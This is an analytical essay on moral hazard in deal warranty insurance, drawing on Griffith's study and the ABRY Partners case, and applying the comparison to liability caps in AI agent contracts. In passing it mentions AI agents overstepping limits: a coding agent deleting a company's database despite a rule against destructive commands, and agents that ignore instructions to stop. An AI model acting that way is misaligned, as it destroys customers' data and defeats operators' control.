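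Fasken reports more recent data from the SRS Acquiom study, in which 95% of insured deals had no warranty of full disclosure, a seller's statement that it has left out nothing important. This could be a sign of weaker disclosure, but Fasken doesn't give the figure for uninsured deals, so the omission may have little to do with insurance.

Griffith's sample probably underrepresents the deals in which sellers kept the least liability. The agreements came from securities filings, which private companies generally do not have to make, and 83% of the insured deals in the sample had a publicly traded buyer. The survey respondents, however, estimated that private equity funds were the buyers in 72% of insured deals. They also estimated that about a third of recent policies covered sales with no seller indemnity, but only 38 of the 270 insured contracts (14%) had none.

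Griffith identified insured deals by searching for references to the insurance, so the uninsured group may include some insured deals whose contracts did not mention a policy. Insured deals were also smaller on average, at $407 million compared with $562 million for uninsured ones, and the comparisons of contract terms do not adjust for this difference.

### Who buys the insurance and who claims on it

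If sellers became less careful, more of their warranties should prove false. The most detailed evidence comes from one global insurer's records of 1,690 policies for sales of private companies between 2011 and 2016. The companies were worth $470 billion in total.

Compared with about 33,000 other acquisitions, the insured ones were more often in industries with volatile share prices and, once the analysis accounted for who was buying and selling, in industries with weak financial controls. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but so would caution, because insurance is worth more to any buyer when the facts are uncertain. The insurer recognized some of the difference in risk and charged more where controls were weak, but claims were no more common there.

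Private equity sellers were more likely than corporate sellers to be involved in an insured deal, the premiums on their deals were higher, and their buyers were more likely to make a claim. This is consistent with moral hazard, since a fund wants to distribute the proceeds to its investors and keep no liability afterwards. But the pattern could also arise because funds sell riskier companies. The records include claims only for insured deals, so they cannot show whether the same sellers would have made fewer errors if they had remained liable.

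By September 2017, buyers had made claims on 26.6% of the policies from 2011 but 11.6% of those from 2016, probably because buyers with newer policies had had less time to discover problems. A 2024 market review on JD Supra reported a claim rate of about one policy in six.

No comparable record exists for uninsured sales. Most respondents who answered Griffith's question on the subject thought buyers were as likely to claim on a policy as on a seller's indemnity. Even if they were right, this would not prove that sellers were equally careful with and without insurance. An insured buyer has longer to claim, often under a contract that counts smaller errors as breaches, and avoids a dispute with a seller who may now be managing the business on its behalf. These differences should produce more claims under insurance even if sellers' disclosures were equally accurate. But an insured buyer has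 little reason to report a loss well below the retention.

### Larger payouts in 2025

In 2018, the people Griffith surveyed said that the great majority of claims fell within the retention, so insurers seldom paid. Insurers have since paid substantial amounts. *2026 RWI Claims Report* (Spinelli, 2026) says that the broker WTW's North American clients recovered more than $150 million in 2025. The average payment was a record of about $7.3 million, around half of the policy limit. *Euclid Transactional flags rising RWI claims severity in latest report* (Recamara, 2026) gives a similar average for another large insurance program, which made 44 payments of about $7.1 million each, totaling more than $314 million, in its most recent year.

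The number of claims is harder to interpret. Claims Journal (2026) reported that clients of the broker Marsh made 289 new claims in 2025, and that claims had fallen by 9%. Recamara, in *W&I claims hit $650 million as financial statement breaches drive severity surge*, reported that Marsh's global notifications had risen by 35% to 665. The two reports presumably cover different sets of policies. Neither gives the number of claims per policy, so neither shows whether sellers' statements had become less reliable.

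The higher payouts may reflect careless sellers, but they are not conclusive either, because the size of a claim also depends on the price the buyer paid. If the buyer paid 12 times annual earnings, an error that overstates those earnings by $1 million can support a $12 million claim. At six times earnings, the same error can support a $6 million claim. A few large claims also strongly affect the totals. In the Marsh data that Claims Journal described, claims of more than $20 million made up less than 8% of those paid but about 43% of the money.

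The JD Supra review comes closest to testing whether a seller's stake affects claims. It says there is "no evidence" that deals without a seller indemnity lead to more claims or larger payouts, but it gives no claims figures. It also reports that insurers used to charge noticeably more for such deals, and that the difference has shrunk considerably since 2020. This is some evidence for the review's position, because insurers lose money when sellers are careless. But competition may also have reduced the difference, since insurers were competing so hard in 2023 that a $50 million deal often attracted more than 20 quotes.

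More importantly, this comparison is between sellers who owe nothing and sellers who typically owe about 0.5% of the price. Under the model, these two groups would differ little. In the earlier example, a developer spent nothing on safety whether it bore none of a $10 million loss or a fifth of it. Incentives would differ more between a 10% indemnity and a 0.5% one, but the review does not compare claims at those two levels.

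### Liability caps without insurance

A liability cap can reduce a seller's exposure without an insurer, which is closer to the position of an AI developer whose contract limits what it owes. Nobody appears to have measured whether company sellers with lower caps disclose less accurately.

One obstacle is that caps in uninsured sales vary little. Griffith found them fairly consistently around 10% of the price. The main exceptions were the 44 of 274 uninsured contracts that had no indemnity at all. Griffith did not examine whether the warranties in those 44 were different or proved false more often. Sales of public companies are a poor substitute, even though their sellers usually owe nothing after closing. Public companies face penalties under securities law for false disclosures, so their behavior is weak evidence about sellers who face no such penalties.

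Even if inaccurate disclosures were more common under low caps, the caps might not be the cause. A seller that trusts its accounts can offer a high cap at little expected cost, while one that suspects a problem will push for a low cap. This adverse selection could produce the whole pattern. Buyers also react to a low cap by checking more thoroughly or offering less, which could hide part of any decline in the seller's care.

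In a capped sale without insurance, the buyer bears any loss above the cap, so it has good reason to pay more for a company with reliable records. An insured buyer has less reason to do so, because the insurer will cover most errors. Insurance therefore weakens both the price and the liability incentives for sellers to be careful. If sellers in insured deals do turn out to be less careful, a cap alone might reduce care by less.

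High liability also has a drawback, because a seller can avoid it by refusing to give a warranty. Fasken reports that 22% of deals in the latest SRS Acquiom data had no cybersecurity warranty, up from 5% in 2024, and suggests that rapid advances in AI may have made sellers more worried about cyber risks. If so, some sellers responded to a growing risk by making no promise about it, which leaves the buyer with less information than a warranty with a low cap would.

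### A test that could settle it

A decisive study would count the false warranties in sales of similar companies. It would compare sellers who carry a 10% indemnity with sellers who owe nothing, all in deals without insurance, to measure the effect of liability itself. It would then compare insured and uninsured deals in which the seller owes nothing, to see whether insurance makes a further difference. The count could not rely on claims, because buyers claim for different reasons under a policy than under an indemnity. An auditor would have to check every company in the same way, perhaps a year after the sale, and record even errors too small to claim for.

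The study would also need some deals to have insurance for reasons unrelated to the seller's honesty or care. The 2021 boom may have produced such deals. According to the JD Supra review, many underwriters had so much business that year that they turned away deals worth less than $200 million. The owners of a $190 million company and a $210 million company were probably about equally careful by habit, but the owner of the smaller one was more likely to have to give the buyer an indemnity. If auditors found more errors in companies just above the threshold, that would be good evidence that sellers take less care when an insurer bears the loss. The study would require private records from insurers and buyers, because no public database contains policy terms and claims for individual deals.

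## How deal insurers protect diligence, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Insurers stand to lose money if sellers and buyers stop looking for faults in a business, so they leave part of each loss with the parties and check how the buyer investigated. They also refuse to cover anything the buyer knew about and keep the right to sue a seller that lied. These controls have gaps, and competition between insurers has loosened several of them.

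### Shrinking retentions

Until about 2016, according to people Griffith surveyed, the retention was often 2% of the price, which the buyer and seller split equally. By 2018 it was usually 1%. *Transaction Liability Market Update 2025* (2025), by Lockton, a broker that arranges these policies, puts the usual range at 0.45% to 0.60%. In about 65% of the deals for which Lockton arranged cover in 2024 and 2025, the seller gave no indemnity for its general warranties. In such deals the buyer generally bears the whole retention, according to *A Review of Emerging Trends in Mergers & Acquisitions* (2021), a guide for insurers by the law firm Hinshaw.

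In the earlier example of a $100 million sale, the buyer discovered a $4 million inventory error. The parties would share that loss as follows:

| Terms | Seller pays | Buyer pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% retention, split equally | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 1% retention, split equally | $500,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |
| 0.5% retention, no seller indemnity | $0 | $500,000 | $3.5 million |

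Griffith notes that even 1% of a $500 million price is $5 million. That gives a buyer good reason to investigate, but it does not make a seller search its own records if the seller pays none of it.

### An audit of the buyer's investigation

Early insurers investigated the company themselves. This could take months, which helps explain why few parties used the insurance. Today, an insurer gives a quick non-binding quote. If the buyer goes ahead, the insurer's lawyers read the draft contract, the records the seller has put in an online "data room", and the reports by the buyer's advisers. They then question the buyer's team on a call that lasts about two hours. The review takes two weeks at most, and often only a weekend.

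Nearly three-quarters of those who answered Griffith's question about this said insurers never had direct access to the seller. Hinshaw adds that accountants and other advisers generally share their reports only if the insurer agrees not to rely on them, because they do not want to be sued over mistakes. The insurer's review can therefore establish, for example, that the buyer's team looked at the tax records, but it is much less likely to reveal that the seller left some out.

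In Griffith's survey, 79% of respondents said that diligence findings were much more likely to lead to an exclusion than to a different premium, and the rest said somewhat more likely. In the economic model, a premium that falls as the insured party takes more care gives that party a reason to be careful. An exclusion can have a similar effect by leaving the buyer with the risk, but only where the insurer's lawyers notice the weakness. It also puts the pressure on the buyer, who knows less about the company than the seller does.

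### When finding a problem costs the buyer its cover

The exclusion of known problems stops the buyer from insuring a loss it already expects. One major insurer's standard policy defines the buyer's team to include anyone who conducted or supervised the diligence or negotiated the contract, so a buyer can't preserve its cover by making sure only its lawyers know about a problem. When a buyer makes a claim, the insurer searches diligence memos, board papers and presentations to the buyer's investment committee for any mention of the problem, according to National Law Review's *Managing Representation & Warranty Insurance Claims* (2026).

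Griffith calls the result a "Catch-22". A buyer loses cover for a risk it finds, but may also lose cover if it does not look hard enough. To keep as much cover as possible, a buyer might investigate in a way that satisfies the insurer but turns up little that is new. One insurer told Griffith that the parties sometimes drop a warranty if the policy will not cover it. The seller then has no reason to search for problems the warranty would have covered.

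The buyer's interest in the price normally outweighs this. A buyer that finds the $4 million inventory error while it is still negotiating can offer $4 million less. But a deal lawyer admitted to Griffith that "incentives can get screwy" in auctions, where bidders may have to name a price before they investigate. If the winner can no longer change its price but still wants the company, finding the error costs it $3.5 million. The policy excludes known problems, so a winner that finds the error bears the full $4 million, while one that doesn't pays the $500,000 retention and the insurer pays the rest.

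### Why sellers stay liable for lies

Insurance law generally lets an insurer rescind, or cancel, a policy if the policyholder gave it false information that mattered, even by mistake. This is little use against a dishonest seller, because the policyholder is usually the buyer and the policy covers false information from the seller. A broker told Griffith that insurers never rescind these policies.

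An insurer can use subrogation to recover money from the seller, but usually only for fraud. *Subrogation Rights in R&W Insurance Policies*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, explains that policies often waive the insurer's right to sue the seller in every other case. In Delaware, whose law governs many company sales, the boundary between fraud and carelessness comes largely from a judge's decision in a case about a magazine publisher.

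The private equity firm ABRY Partners bought F&W Publications from another private equity firm, Providence Equity Partners, for $500 million. The contract capped the seller's liability at $20 million. ABRY later alleged that F&W had inflated its earnings, partly by sending new subscribers back issues so it could record their payments as revenue sooner. ABRY claimed the business was worth about $400 million and sued to undo the sale.

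Strine (2006) ruled in *ABRY Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC* that the cap would not protect the seller if the seller had lied in the contract or had known that the publisher's statements in the contract were false. ABRY could recover no more than $20 million if the seller had been careless or even reckless, or if the publisher's managers had lied without the seller's knowledge.

Strine saw no moral or economic case for letting a seller limit what it owes for lying. But he thought the parties could fairly bargain over how thoroughly a seller checks its own statements, especially when both are experienced investment firms. The *Restatement*, a leading summary of American contract law, would have denied protection to reckless sellers too. Strine denied it only to sellers who lied, partly because he worried that judges and juries might mistake ordinary errors for something worse. A later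 opinion from the Delaware Courts restates the rule that a cap does not limit what a buyer can recover for knowing lies in the contract.

Sellers that buy their own insurance cannot count on it to pay for fraud either. Hinshaw describes how the owners of Packerland, a whey protein business, paid their buyer $10 million to settle allegations that they had concealed a product's adulteration. They tried to recover the money under their own warranty policy, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017. The policy excluded fraud. The sale contract capped the owners' liability for most honest errors at $1.5 million. The policy's retention was the same amount, so the insurer owed nothing for those errors.

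Liability for fraud discourages a seller from hiding what it knows, but it gives the seller no reason to find out more. A seller with little other liability even has a reason not to search its records, because if it finds a problem it has to disclose it or lie, whereas if it never searches it can sign the same warranty honestly and keep the protection of the cap on its liability.

Insurers also seldom sue sellers, because fraud is hard to prove and insurers do not want a reputation for suing. In Griffith's survey, 83% had never seen an insurer assert its subrogation rights, which let it try to recover a paid claim from the seller. More than twice as many had seen a request to waive those rights as had seen an insurer use them. In June 2025, Liberty Surplus Insurance sued Owner Resource Group and three former executives over alleged fraud, seeking to recover a $12.2 million claim it had paid.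 The suit was unusual enough that *RWI Insurer Exercises Rarely Used Right of Subrogation* (Dunaevsky, 2025) reported it as news. But the buyer may still pursue a seller that lies. In one case that Lockton describes, the insurer waived its right to sue in return for a modest discount on the claim, which left the buyer free to pursue the seller for the rest of its loss.

### The insurer relies on the buyer, and the buyer on the insurer

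Griffith mainly objects that this system of protection is circular. The insurer investigates little itself because it assumes that a buyer spending $100 million will want to get the price right. But the buyer can accept a less reliable account of the business because the insurer will pay if the price turns out to be wrong. The seller, who could check the facts most easily, has little left to lose from an honest mistake.

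The buyer still has some reason to be careful. With a $500,000 retention and a $10 million limit, it bears any loss above $10.5 million. Lockton describes a buyer that lost its entire investment after the company's managers had deliberately overstated revenue. The insurers paid their full limits, more than $60 million in total, but this did not cover the loss. Insurers can also pay less than the buyer claims. Griffith's respondents with experience of settling claims estimated that insurers paid 62% of the amounts claimed, although several said that buyers exaggerated their losses. A buyer therefore has good reason to look for anything that could ruin the business. Its incentive is weakest for problems that would cost more than the retention but that the policy would still cover, such as the inventory error.

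### Higher prices but not stricter terms

Griffith wrote when warranty insurance was cheap and more than 20 insurers were competing hard to sell it. Market participants said brokers would stop sending business to any insurer that resisted claims. Griffith thought heavier losses might bring back stricter terms, such as requiring the seller to give a substantial indemnity. But buyers might then abandon the product, because only broad cover makes up for a seller that no longer stands behind its statements.

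Losses have since grown, and prices have started to rise. Of the policies Lockton arranged in 2020, 10% have led to at least one claim, compared with 19% of those from 2022. Average North American premium rates rose by 16% in 2025, according to Marsh data cited in Recamara's *R&W insurance premiums rise sharply as mega deals hit record levels*, but this only returned them to about their 2023 level after a 14% fall in 2024. Three insurers have left the market, and the specialist insurer Euclid Transactional still considers rates too low to be sustainable, as Recamara reported in the article on rising claims. Spinelli says insurers are reconsidering how they select risks, handle claims and use subrogation.

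However, insurers have barely tightened the terms that affect how careful the parties are. Woodruff Sawyer's *Insurance Trends in Private Equity* says that the broker was receiving 10 to 15 quotes per deal in the second quarter of 2025 and every insurer offered cover without a seller indemnity. The law firm Proskauer reports that buyers can still sometimes get a policy with no retention. Lockton finds few deal-specific exclusions. A price rise that applies to everyone helps insurers pay claims, but it gives sellers no more reason to be careful than the flat premium in the model.

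Insurers have become stricter about some risks. They began to examine warranties about customer relationships more closely after several large losses in which sellers had wrongly described those relationships as secure. Some insurers also exclude copyright claims if the company being sold trains its own AI model on public data.

Lockton says that insurers no longer charge meaningfully more for deals with no seller indemnity, which similar claim rates may explain. Buyers had made claims on 7% of its 2024 policies where the seller gave no indemnity and 6% where the seller gave a limited one, though the gap could widen as more claims come in. Lockton's figures are better evidence than the JD Supra review because they include actual claim rates. Like the review, however, they compare sellers who owe nothing with sellers who probably owe very little. Lockton also makes money by arranging these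 policies.

### A seller leaves, but a developer keeps selling

Like an insured seller, an AI developer with a low liability cap can be careless and leave most of the resulting loss to somebody else.

But unlike a founder who sells a company and retires, a developer has future sales to worry about, and its customers can often cancel. This makes moral hazard milder for developers, provided that customers hear about failures and can tell who caused them. Strine made a similar point about private equity firms, which sell one company after another in a fairly small market. A firm known for false statements would get a lower price for its next company. Repeat sales also let insurers raise a developer's or deployer's premium at renewal, whereas the insurer of a company sale sets its price once for three to six years of cover.

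A developer's continual changes to its product have the opposite effect. A deal insurer reviews a business as it stood on a particular date, and the seller's carelessness after the sale can't alter those facts. A developer can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or reduce testing the week after an insurer or customer has approved the agent. Any check therefore goes out of date, and a developer with little liability has less reason to maintain the standard the agent met when it was checked.

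A developer's carelessness is also likely to destroy more value than a seller's. If ABRY was right that it overpaid by $100 million, the seller gained what ABRY lost. Misinformation in company sales still does some wider harm, because buyers who cannot trust sellers may abandon worthwhile deals. When an agent deletes a database, however, the owner loses it and nobody gains. The same drop in care could therefore do far more overall harm with agents, even if the incentive behind it was no stronger.

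### One buyer with a data room, or thousands without

The buyer of a company can read its contracts and accounts before paying. Most deployers see only a product page, some published test results and perhaps a trial version. They know little about the training or about failures at other businesses, so they have trouble rewarding the safer developer. This lack of information makes moral hazard worse. It also removes the investigation that deal insurers depend on, since an insurer cannot audit diligence that the deployer has not done.

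The amount at stake explains much of the difference. Suppose a thorough examination of a company or an agent costs $200,000. For the buyer of a $100 million company, that is 0.2% of the price. A deployer with $40,000 at stake would be paying five times what it could lose. If 10,000 such deployers shared the cost, each would pay $20, but any one of them would do better to let the others pay. A large bank that negotiates its own contract for an agent is much closer to a company buyer, so the comparison fits it best.

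An insurer that covers many deployers could pay for the examination. Griffith explains that deal insurers don't advise sellers on preventing losses partly because what they learn about one company is of little use in the next deal. That obstacle is smaller with agents. If an insurer discovers that an agent ignores instructions to stop, the finding matters to every customer who uses that version. Having many customers could therefore reduce moral hazard, but only if insurers investigate more than they do in company sales and the developer gives them access.

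### Losses above the cap

A deployer with no insurance of its own is like a buyer in a capped, uninsured sale. It bears the loss above the cap, so Griffith's circle does not arise, and moral hazard is milder than in an insured sale if the deployer can identify a safer agent.

As deployers buy insurance, they and their insurers could again rely on each other's checks. An insurer might assume that businesses choose their agents carefully, while the businesses assume that an insurer would not cover a dangerous one. Subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim sue whoever caused the loss, could restore some of the developer's incentive to make agents safe. Deal insurers usually agree to sue sellers only for fraud, but a deployer's insurer that has made no such agreement could also sue the developer for ordinary negligence or breach of contract, up to any cap on the developer's liability.

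Insurers already bring such suits against other technology suppliers. Carrier Management (2026) describes two that reached appeal courts in the past year or so, both after data breaches. In one, Zoll Medical had bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's customers, who then sued. Many agents depend on a similar chain of suppliers, in which the deployer buys the agent from one company but has no contract with the company that supplies the model.

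### Harm to people outside the contract

A false statement in a company sale mostly harms the buyer, who had a chance to investigate and negotiate, but an AI agent can harm people who never agreed to anything. If those people cannot recover their losses, moral hazard is worse than in a company sale, where insurers can at least rely on the buyer's interest in protecting its own money.

A developer's liability cap binds only its customers, so it doesn't limit claims by third parties harmed by an AI agent. If those third parties can sue the developer, moral hazard is milder than in an insured deal, because an insured seller rarely faces a comparable risk from its warranties. Such a claim is more likely to succeed when the agent injures someone than when it causes purely financial loss.

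### Promises that developers do not make

The seller of a company makes dozens of specific statements in the contract, and a cap on its liability does not protect the seller if it knows that one of them is false. A developer that sells its agent "as is" may make hardly any such statements. This makes moral hazard worse, because a developer with fewer statements to check has less reason to look for faults and is less exposed to a claim that it lied.

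Developers publish test results and other claims about safety, but a customer may not be able to rely on them in court. As Strine explains, Delaware courts enforce a clear promise by an experienced business that it did not rely on statements outside the contract, even if it later alleges that those statements were lies. A standard clause saying that the contract is the entire agreement isn't enough to block a fraud claim. But a bank that made the explicit promise and bought an agent because of a fraudulent safety report might have no fraud claim based on that report. To keep that claim, the bank would need the developer to repeat the important findings as warranties in the contract.

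## Liability caps and disclaimers in AI agent contracts

A deployer that wants a developer's safety findings written into its contract usually starts from the developer's standard terms, which commit the developer to very little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Salesforce all cap their liability to a business customer at roughly what that customer paid them over 12 months.

### Twelve months of fees

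Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models directly or build products on them. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, published in May 2025, is similar, and the version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) covers its online business software, which now includes the AI agents it sells as Agentforce.

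| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid for the service at fault in the 12 months before the first incident |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Lost profits and revenue, business interruption, other indirect losses |
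| Promise about performance | None ("as is") | The service will broadly match its documentation | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Exceptions to the cap that help the customer | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct | None |

Google Cloud uses the same 12-month measure for its main services. It also disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas. Anysphere's standard terms for Cursor are less generous, capping liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

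The exclusions differ in ways that could matter in court. Salesforce excludes lost profits of every kind. Anthropic and OpenAI list lost profits as an example of indirect loss, so a customer might argue that it can recover any lost profits that resulted directly from the failure. If OpenAI breaches its own security commitments, its exclusion no longer applies and the customer can claim lost profits, subject to the 12-month cap.

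OpenAI's exception for gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, has more effect on safety. If OpenAI released an agent without any serious testing, a customer that could prove this might recover its whole loss. This gives the company a reason to do basic testing but no reason to do more, because the cap still limits what it owes for ordinary negligence.

### Responsibility for what the agent does

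Developers wrote most of these terms for software in general, but some have added clauses about agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override its main agreement wherever the two conflict, have a section on "dots", its name for its autonomous agents. Customers are "responsible for actions [dots] take" and for any purchases the agents make. They must also set clear instructions and suitable limits, review what the agents do and monitor any accounts the agents can spend from. According to ConductAtlas's change records, OpenAI added this section in autumn 2026.

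Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make the user responsible for "all Actions". According to Anthropic's guide to its policies, these terms also apply to people who use Claude Code through an individual subscription, so they may cover a freelancer or the owner of a small shop. Anthropic's commercial terms contain a more traditional clause requiring the customer to decide whether outputs suit its purpose, and where a person should review them, "before using or sharing Outputs".

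One of Salesforce's agent products runs on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Agentforce Operations Notices and License Information* (2026), Salesforce warns that the product's output may be unpredictable or harmful, and that the customer "assumes all responsibility for such output", including for its safety.

A reasonable argument for clauses like OpenAI's is that a deployer that pays for mistakes will limit an agent's access and spending more carefully. But the clause applies whether the agent follows a bad instruction or ignores a good one. PocketOS could have kept its token out of the agent's reach, but it could not have trained the model to obey Cursor's rule against destructive commands.

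### What autonomous action adds

Liability caps were common in software contracts long before AI agents. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford Law School, Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for subscription software.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Subscription software |
|---|---|---|
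| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

TermScout's database holds thousands of IT agreements, but Mack does not say how many of the sampled agreements came from AI vendors or when TermScout collected them. The seven-point difference in caps could easily reflect a different mix of companies. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* lists such a clause for 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, also 81%.

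The difference in documentation warranties is much larger. A customer without this warranty may have nothing to sue over, which would make the size of the cap irrelevant. OpenAI and Salesforce both give the warranty, so deployers that buy from smaller AI vendors may have less protection, at least on this point, than those that buy from the best-known ones.

Even contracts written specifically for AI agents tend to keep the old cap. In October 2025, the contract-software company GitLaw released a free template for agent vendors. In GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA*, the chief executive of a company that helped with the template complained that ordinary software contracts don't settle who is liable when an agent makes a bad decision. The template settles this in the vendor's favor, and GitLaw advises vendors to cap damages at 12 months' fees and to describe the agent as a tool that assists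 human judgment, so that the customer keeps full responsibility for every decision.

That description fits older software better than it fits agents. A payroll program calculates wages, and a clerk can check the figures before anyone is paid. The check is easy, so it makes sense for the customer to bear the loss if nobody does it. An agent that runs payroll by itself may send the money before anyone sees the figures. The customer could insist on approving each payment, but it bought the agent largely to avoid that work. More of the work of preventing mistakes therefore falls to the developer, but the contract still leaves the loss with the customer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that the supplier largely controls whether an agent complies with the law, within the permissions the customer sets, yet the customer answers for any breach.

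Because an agent can act, its fee is also a poor guide to the loss it could cause. That loss depends on the systems the agent can reach. An agent that costs $200,000 a year might control prices on $500 million of sales. By contrast, a buyer who pays $100 million for a company can seldom lose much more than that, so the seller's traditional indemnity of 10% of the price covers a meaningful part of even the worst loss.

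Standard terms also exclude many of the likely losses. Clifford Chance lists lost profits from a mispriced product, lost revenue while a business is disrupted, customers who leave after an error, and data lost when a coding agent deletes a database. The firm advises companies on such contracts, so it has an interest in finding gaps in them, but the exclusions in the Anthropic and Salesforce terms support its claim.

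### A $10 million loss under a 12-month cap

Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for an agent that manages its orders. During the retailer's busiest week, the agent corrupts the order system and causes a $10 million loss. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the developer owes at most $200,000, or 2% of the loss, and the retailer bears at least $9.8 million.

The developer will often owe less than that. If repairs cost $150,000 and the other $9.85 million is lost profit, Salesforce's exclusions would leave the retailer with a claim for $150,000. Anthropic makes no promise about performance, so the retailer would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence, to which Anthropic's limits also apply.

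The cap can be even lower depending on which fees count toward it. Anthropic and OpenAI count what the customer has already paid, so a retailer that pays monthly and has the failure after two months could recover only about $33,000. Salesforce usually bills annually in advance, which avoids that problem, but it counts only fees for the service at fault. If the agent accounts for $40,000 of a $200,000 Salesforce bill, the cap is $40,000, or 0.4% of the loss.

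Salesforce's cap also applies to all claims under the agreement combined, so once the company has paid the full amount for one failure, it owes the customer nothing for later ones.

Even Salesforce's promise that the product will match its documentation is worth little here. If Salesforce breaks the promise and does not fix the problem within 30 days, the customer may cancel and get back its prepaid fees for the rest of the term. If the cancellation took effect halfway through the year, the retailer would receive up to $100,000 for the six months of service it will not use, and nothing toward the $10 million.

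If the vendor runs its agent on another company's model, the model provider is even better protected. The vendor owes the retailer at most $200,000, so it could try to recover no more than that from the provider for this loss. The two companies that could have made the agent safer would therefore together bear 2% of the loss. A direct claim by the retailer against the provider for purely financial harm might well fail.

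On the accident curve used earlier, a developer with one such customer would spend nothing on safety. With 100 such customers, it would spend about $460,000, but each customer would face a 1% chance of failure, 50 times the efficient level. These results assume that a failure costs the developer only what its contract requires it to pay.

### The case for relying on customers

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell challenged that assumption for consumer products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that the threat of lawsuits adds little to the safety of widely sold products, because a company already loses sales once customers hear that its product is dangerous. They also estimated that it takes more than a dollar in legal costs to get a dollar to a victim.

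A developer could defend its liability cap with an argument made mainly about products that injure people. Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", which implies that customers would have to pay more without them. If customers also pay more for a safer agent, the developer has a reason to make one without anyone having to pay legal fees.

In the earlier example of a $10 million failure, a $1 million cap raised the total cost of safety spending and accidents by $44,000 when customers could see half of the difference in safety between agents. If each dollar of compensation costs another dollar in legal fees, the cap is cheaper overall, because removing it would save that $44,000 but raise expected legal costs from $36,000 to $200,000.

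If customers can see none of the difference, removing the cap saves $378,000 even after legal costs. The two arrangements cost the same when customers see about 30% of the difference. (These figures leave out the extra care a developer would take to avoid its own legal bills.) The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how well customers can compare agents' safety.

In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modeled a company that settles lawsuits confidentially, so later customers cannot use earlier accidents to judge how safe its products are. In their model, the company therefore gains less from making its products safe, and they are less safe on average than if it had committed to openness.

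AI contracts contain several terms that could have a similar effect. Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to take disputes to arbitration, which is normally private, though Anysphere no longer does. Salesforce treats its contract terms and prices as confidential. It also forbids using its services to monitor their performance or for other "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Deployers will still notice when an agent damages their own business, but they would take some risk by testing it systematically and publishing the results for other buyers.

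A developer with a safe agent could get around this by offering a higher cap, as someone selling a company can if they trust its accounts. Suppose the developer raises the retailer's cap from $200,000 to $2 million. If its agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 million loss each year, the additional $1.8 million of liability costs the developer an average of $1,800 a year. The same offer would cost a rival an average of $18,000 a year if its agent had a 1% chance of causing that loss. Customers could therefore learn something about an agent's safety from a high cap that they could not learn from an advertisement.

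The published terms show little sign of this kind of competition, since four large companies all use the same 12-month measure. This may be because customers do not look at caps when they choose an agent. Developers may also fear that a single flaw in a shared model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. A developer with a very safe agent might refuse a higher cap for that reason alone.

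### What it costs to lose a customer

A developer that causes a $10 million loss can also expect to lose the customer. Suppose it keeps half of the retailer's $200,000 annual fee as profit, and the retailer would otherwise have stayed for five more years. Losing the retailer then costs the developer $500,000, more than twice what it owes under the cap. Together, the two amounts equal 7% of the $10 million loss. If the failure becomes public and ten similar customers also leave, the developer loses another $5 million, which brings its total cost to 57% of the original loss.

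Competition can weaken this incentive by reducing the profit on each customer. If rival agents are so similar that the developer keeps only 10% of each fee as profit, losing the retailer costs it $100,000, and losing ten more customers costs $1 million. Adding the $200,000 it owes under the cap brings the developer's total cost to $1.3 million, which is 13% of the loss instead of 57%.

*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua, 2017) analyzes how competition affects the amount of liability companies need to bear to take enough care. When rival products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation is worth less, so companies need to bear more liability. The number of competitors has a less predictable effect, because a company with a smaller share of the market also saves less by cutting its safety spending. In the model, making companies bear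 the whole loss could make customers careless, while partial liability and concern for reputation can together produce the right level of safety. That supports having some cap, but a cap based on fees doesn't depend on the size of the possible loss or the value of the developer's reputation.

Trout thinks market pressure is a useful supplement to liability when a product harms its own buyer, particularly if the losses are small. But Trout expects the race for market share to distort leading AI developers' research spending. A company that believes it must win customers now or disappear will put less weight on profits it might lose in five years.

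Customers also differ in how easily they can leave. A business on Anthropic's commercial terms can cancel at any time. Salesforce's customers generally cannot cancel or reduce a subscription before it ends, and it renews for another year unless they give 30 days' notice. OpenAI customers who commit to a minimum spend usually have to pay it even if they stop using the product. A retailer with ten months left on its contract may put up with an unreliable agent because it has already paid, and the developer may have fixed the fault by the renewal date.

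Leaving the vendor may also put no pressure on the company that trained the model. A deployer that drops Cursor after a failure by Claude can move to another coding agent that also runs on Claude, in which case Anthropic loses no business. If a vendor uses models from several providers, the deployer may not even know which model failed.

A vendor like Salesforce can judge models much better than any single deployer can, because it can compare several providers' models and see how each performs for many customers. It could also move a large amount of business away from a model that keeps causing trouble. Market pressure on model providers may therefore be strongest from vendors. But a vendor will use that power to improve safety only if it loses something when agents fail, and its own liability cap protects it from most of its customers' losses.

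Little direct evidence shows that deployers choose or abandon agents because of safety. The most useful data would compare cancellation rates after a published failure with those for similar agents that had no such failure, but no developer appears to have released these figures. Even a sudden fall in sales would be hard to interpret, because models change so often that customers may be leaving for a cheaper or more capable one.

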